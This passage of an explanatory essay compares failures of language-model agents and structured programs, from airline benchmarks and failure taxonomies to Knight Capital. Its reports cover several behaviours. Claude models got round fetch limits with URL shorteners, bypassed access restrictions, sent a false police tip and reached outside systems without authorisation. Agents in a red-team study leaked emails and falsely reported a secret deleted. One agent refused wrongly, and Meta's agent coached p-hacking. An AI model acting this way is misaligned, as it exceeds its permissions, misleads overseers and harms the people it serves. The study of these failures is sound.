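Winikoff attributes the failures on tasks 1, 36 and 37 to misapplied policy and argues that simple symbolic checks could easily prevent such errors. This is true of tasks 1 and 36. In task 37 the model wrongly refused a request, and a check that only blocks actions doesn't run when the model refuses. To prevent that error, the airline would need an eligibility tool that the model must call before it approves or refuses a request. The tool would also need data on whether the passenger took the flight, which Winikoff does not list among the details in a reservation record. If a programmer assumed that every past flight had been used, the tool would make the same mistake as the model.

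Task 27 looks like an error in the benchmark. The policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer, whose flight was late, did neither. The benchmark still marks refusing compensation as wrong, so an agent with a perfectly coded policy would fail this task every time.

The check would therefore have prevented two of the six failures that seem genuine, and an eligibility tool might have prevented a third. For an airline with 10,000 requests a month, preventing two failures in every 50 requests would mean about 400 fewer wrongful changes. The 24-hour rule takes only a line or two of code, but keeping it correct takes more work. The policy now exists in English for the model and in code for the check, so every revision needs two edits and new tests on borderline cases. Someone also has to review blocked requests, or a faulty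 rule like the one that confused a change of airport with a change of destination could go unnoticed for months. A rule that wrongly blocked 4% of requests would cause as many errors as the check prevented, although a wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrongful cancellation.

The displayed runs may also be unrepresentative. Qwen3-Max succeeded in 86% of them, but its score on the airline tasks is 71%. Winikoff left another 150 runs for later study. If the 71% covers all 200 runs, the model failed 58 of them, including 51 of the 150 he has not yet examined. The share of those 51 failures that a coded check could prevent may be quite different.

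### Sorting failures into types

Larger studies sort failures from many systems. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, gathered 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults in it. Their scheme has 65 types of failure. These are some of the most common:

| Type of failure | Share of GitHub records | Share of records from papers |
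|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool failed | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misused a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| The agent mishandled a constraint | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The input had the wrong format | 5.4% | 0% |
| The agent ran unsafe code | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it observed | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent planned badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Bad planning's share of the failures recorded in papers is almost 12 times its share of those recorded on GitHub. Both columns leave out successful runs, so their percentages aren't failure rates. Researchers who study planning report planning failures, while programmers are more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong answer. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for words such as "crash" and "timeout", which probably favoured visible failures further. They warn that their percentages don't show how common each failure is in practice.

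In 47.5% of the GitHub cases, the main cause was outside the agent, such as a service going down or changing its interface. Replacing the language model would not prevent these faults. A BDI agent that called the same service would meet them too, though it might recover differently.

Assigning the labels took several steps. A language model that had not seen the categories split each GitHub discussion into single faults, and people checked the divisions. One person with five years of professional programming experience assigned the labels, a second language model reviewed them, and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. To test the result, another person labelled 150 of the GitHub records and 80 of the others without seeing the earlier labels. Li and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

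κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The value of κ was 0.71 for whether the agent or something else caused a GitHub failure. This corresponds to agreement on roughly 85% of records, because the two main labels are about equally common. κ was 0.65 for the exact type of failure, so small differences between types may be due to labelling disagreements.

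Leaving the whole diagnosis to a language model would be much less reliable. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, found that GPT-5.1, the best model they tried, correctly identified the type of failure in only 18.15% of cases when working alone. Their system first converts a run into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then asks a model narrow questions about it, such as whether an action matches the stated purpose of the previous step. It reached between 28% and 54% on a set of runs with deliberately inserted faults. Diagnosis is difficult partly because capable agents repair many early errors, so the first mistake in a run is often not the one that ruins it.

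Studies that include successful runs avoid the problem of the missing denominator, at least for the tasks they test. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The sample contained 30 random runs of each model on each of ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig, who works for the company that makes the benchmark, did not start from a fixed list of categories but noted patterns while reading. Four kept recurring:

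- The agent acted before checking, for example by guessing the column names of a database.
- When something was missing, it used a plausible substitute.
- Irrelevant data in its context led it to a wrong conclusion.
- On more demanding tasks, it produced malformed tool calls or got stuck repeating itself.

The substitutions resemble an error in Winikoff's search-and-rescue test. He reversed the drone's list of priorities so that exploring always came first. In one situation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still recommended delivering food and water, which would be sensible in a real rescue but broke the written rule. A program that sorted the duties by their listed priority would not make this mistake.

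Training can also reduce such failures. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of Roig's three models. It has the same architecture as the lower-scoring DeepSeek V3, and Roig attributes the improvement to additional reinforcement learning. All three models are from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so the four patterns may be less frequent in newer models.

Teams of agents have further ways to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) describes 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify work or stop at the right time. Li and colleagues compared their own failure types with these modes and found that 63% of their GitHub records fell into types with no counterpart among the 14. The failures a study reports as common therefore depend largely on which systems it collected them from.

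### Agents on real websites and in real inboxes

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
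- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

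The shortened addresses show a limit of coded checks. Anthropic does not describe the rule in detail, but the fetching tool presumably tested the address that the model supplied, and a shortened address looks different but leads to the same page. If so, the rule worked as written but missed a case that its designers had not foreseen. This is the domain coverage problem again, except that here the agent itself produced the unforeseen case. Checking the final address instead would close this gap. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the broader step of cutting live web access for internal evaluations. That protects real websites during those tests, but it isn't an option for an agent whose job is to use the web.

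Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to four outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives unusually full figures on how many transcripts the company searched. A separate report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

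| Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unauthorised accesses | 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 unauthorised accesses | 9.2 million transcripts flagged for closer review | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 unauthorised accesses | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of the UK test | 1 in 5 |

The first three rows describe almost the same incidents, yet the rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those agents had little opportunity to break into anything. The UK test gave the model internet access in every run, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. "Unsanctioned actions" may also include behaviour less serious than breaking into a system. None of these figures estimates how often a customer's agent would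 do something similar.

The incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. In the largest search, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, so the count would leave out any incident that Claude failed to recognise.

Independent researchers have looked for failures by inviting people to cause them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail.

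One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number on request, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the text of the email that contained it. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they were still doing so after nine days. A researcher also asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

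Shapira and colleagues compare the wiped email setup to the frame problem, because the agent didn't consider that its owner would also lose the use of the email program. Language models can usually explain such consequences when asked. Here, as in several of the earlier experiments, that knowledge did not affect the action.

Ordinary code could have prevented much of this. The requests for the email list and the wipe both came from outsiders, so a rule that reserved such actions for the owner would have blocked both. A turn limit would have stopped the endless conversation. One agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then answered the next message anyway, because its harness gave it no way to ignore people. These are gaps in the harness, and the study shows what can happen when an agent has wide permissions and few controls, not what a well-restricted agent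 would do. An owner-only rule would also stop the agent from sharing a file with a colleague who needs it.

Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate a failure rate, and their study can't be used to calculate one. Their participants were looking for weaknesses, and one success is enough to prove a weakness exists. The researchers also describe attacks that failed, including prompt injections and a request for help with forging emails.

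### Keeping the model away from the calculations

Many public designs also have few controls. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 shared workflows for n8n, a platform for connecting applications with little programming. Most used a language model for some steps and ordinary logic for others. Only 1,829 (30%) contained any error handling, and Tang and colleagues could connect it to a model's output in only 684 (11%). The usual settings were to continue after an error or to try again, and neither helps when the model returns a well-formed but wrong answer. The workflows are templates with no record of actual runs, so they show how people plan for failure but not how often it happens.

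Meta built an agent with much tighter limits. It helps employees with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, while fixed code calculates every number (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026, *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*).

Suppose an employee asks for a report on an experiment every morning. The model first finds out which dates have data, then requests results for those dates. The tools reject any date outside the experiment and include a health check with every set of results. A template then blocks the report if a section is empty or if a table does not link to a result that the code produced. The model has to repair a blocked report before anyone receives it.

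The engineers originally let the model write its own Python programs to reach Meta's data. They discovered malformed requests only when a program ran, so they replaced most of these programs with commands that take fixed arguments. They kept Python for unusual cases, and the agent still has some freedom to investigate. It once took ten minutes to trace a strange result to double counting, a problem that no written procedure covered. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

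All this structure took a lot of work. The agent has 97 written procedures, and 52 of them help establish whether a result can be trusted. Nearly half of all requests are just for results. Experts also have to write test questions with known answers, and the engineers run some of these questions every day to detect changes that break something.

The evidence that the limits work is less detailed than the description of them. In a controlled comparison, the template made repeated reports more alike, but similar reports can all contain the same mistake. Daley and colleagues give no overall error rate, though they report that correctness "dropped meaningfully" when they connected the same agent to a question forum, where it had no template to fill in and no results to cite. They regard this drop as their clearest evidence for the template. But forum questions may be harder, and a language model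 judged the answers.

Some failures get past the limits. If the model doesn't load the procedure it needs, its instructions have no effect and no error appears. Correct numbers can also support a false conclusion. In a number of sessions, the agent advised employees who wanted a positive result on how to get one, such as by leaving out unfavourable days. Suppose a product change has no effect and an employee makes 20 independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the code calculates all 20 correctly. The fixed code could not prevent such searches for a positive result because the model and the employee still chose what to calculate. Meta now audits finished sessions for them.

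### A stalled spacecraft and a runaway trading program

Structured systems have failed in use too, sometimes despite formal verification. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the space probe Deep Space 1. Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnostic component that compared the probe's behaviour with a model of how its parts should work. On the second day, the program failed to switch off the probe's engine on schedule. The rest of the software seemed to be working, but the plan had stopped. Controllers noticed and ended the run.

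The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. In outline, this kind of error happens as follows:

1. Thread A checks whether an event has happened and finds that it hasn't.
2. Before A begins to wait for the event, thread B signals that it has happened.
3. A begins to wait for a signal that has already passed.
4. B waits for A, so neither can continue.

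Programmers prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads can't interrupt, but this code lacked one. The fault appeared only if B's signal arrived in the brief gap between A's check and its wait, which had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

NASA researchers had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in 1997, when they built a formal model of part of the executive and examined it with the model checker SPIN. They found five errors in how threads interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. But the deadlock in space came from a neighbouring part of the program that the analysis had not covered. After the failure, a separate team used formal analysis on the suspect code and found the error quickly. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues,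 2000) describes both analyses.

The incident supports using formal verification to find rare faults, but it also shows that a proof about one component gives little assurance about others. The damage was small because people were watching and could take back control. Remote Agent resumed work three days later and met all the experiment's objectives, including handling several simulated equipment failures.

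Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had far less time to react. On 1 August 2012 its automated trading system lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm:

1. The system still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted how much of a customer's order the system had filled. They did not retest Power Peg, which needed that count to know when to stop.
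3. In 2012, programmers wrote a new function and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers.
4. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because it never registered that an order was complete.

The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, the system had sent employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

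Being able to inspect every rule in this system helped only if someone did so, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The loss also shows how quickly a fixed program can repeat a mistake. An independent limit on the firm's total holdings could have cut the loss sharply, and the SEC faulted Knight for inadequate controls of this kind. Such a limit works much like the policy check for the airline's language model, in that separate code reduces the harm when the component that makes the decisions is wrong.

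### Counting failures without counting runs

Remote Agent and Knight Capital are well known because one failed in space and the other nearly destroyed a company. They can't show how often structured systems fail, any more than *Agents of Chaos* can do this for language-model agents. The number of failures that reach the public depends on three things:

reports = runs × failure rate × share of failures reported

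An invented example shows how misleading the number of reports can be:

| | Language-model agent | Structured program |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a year | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.05% |
| Failures | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 80% |
| Reports | 200 | 4,000 |

The structured program generates 20 times as many reports although it fails one-fortieth as often. Different figures could make the reports just as misleading in the opposite direction. The cases in this section include the number of reports, and occasionally the number of runs, but almost never the other two quantities.

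The share of failures that get reported probably differs a great deal between the two designs. A program that halts or loses millions attracts attention, while a language-model agent that gives a wrong answer may not. But AI companies now search their own transcripts and publish what they find, and researchers spend weeks trying to make language-model agents misbehave. Few people examine an airline's refund program that closely. A company that replaces an unreliable agent of either design may never mention it.

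Companies also use the two designs for different work. At Microsoft, for example, ordinary code handles the most predictable network incidents, which should lower the code's failure rate. Companies are likely to choose fixed programs for work where mistakes are expensive, which would make failures of structured systems look more severe.

For these reasons, the records can't show whether one design fails less often in use than the other, or whether structured programs fail rarely but disastrously. If reported incidents fell from one year to the next, agents might have improved, people might have used them less, or companies might have stopped looking for failures.

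An airline that used both designs could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by assigning similar requests to each agent at random, counting every run, and recording refusals and handovers as well as errors. To find silent failures, staff would check a random sample of the runs that appeared to succeed. If they checked 300 from each agent and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that each agent's rate of hidden errors in such runs was below about 1%.
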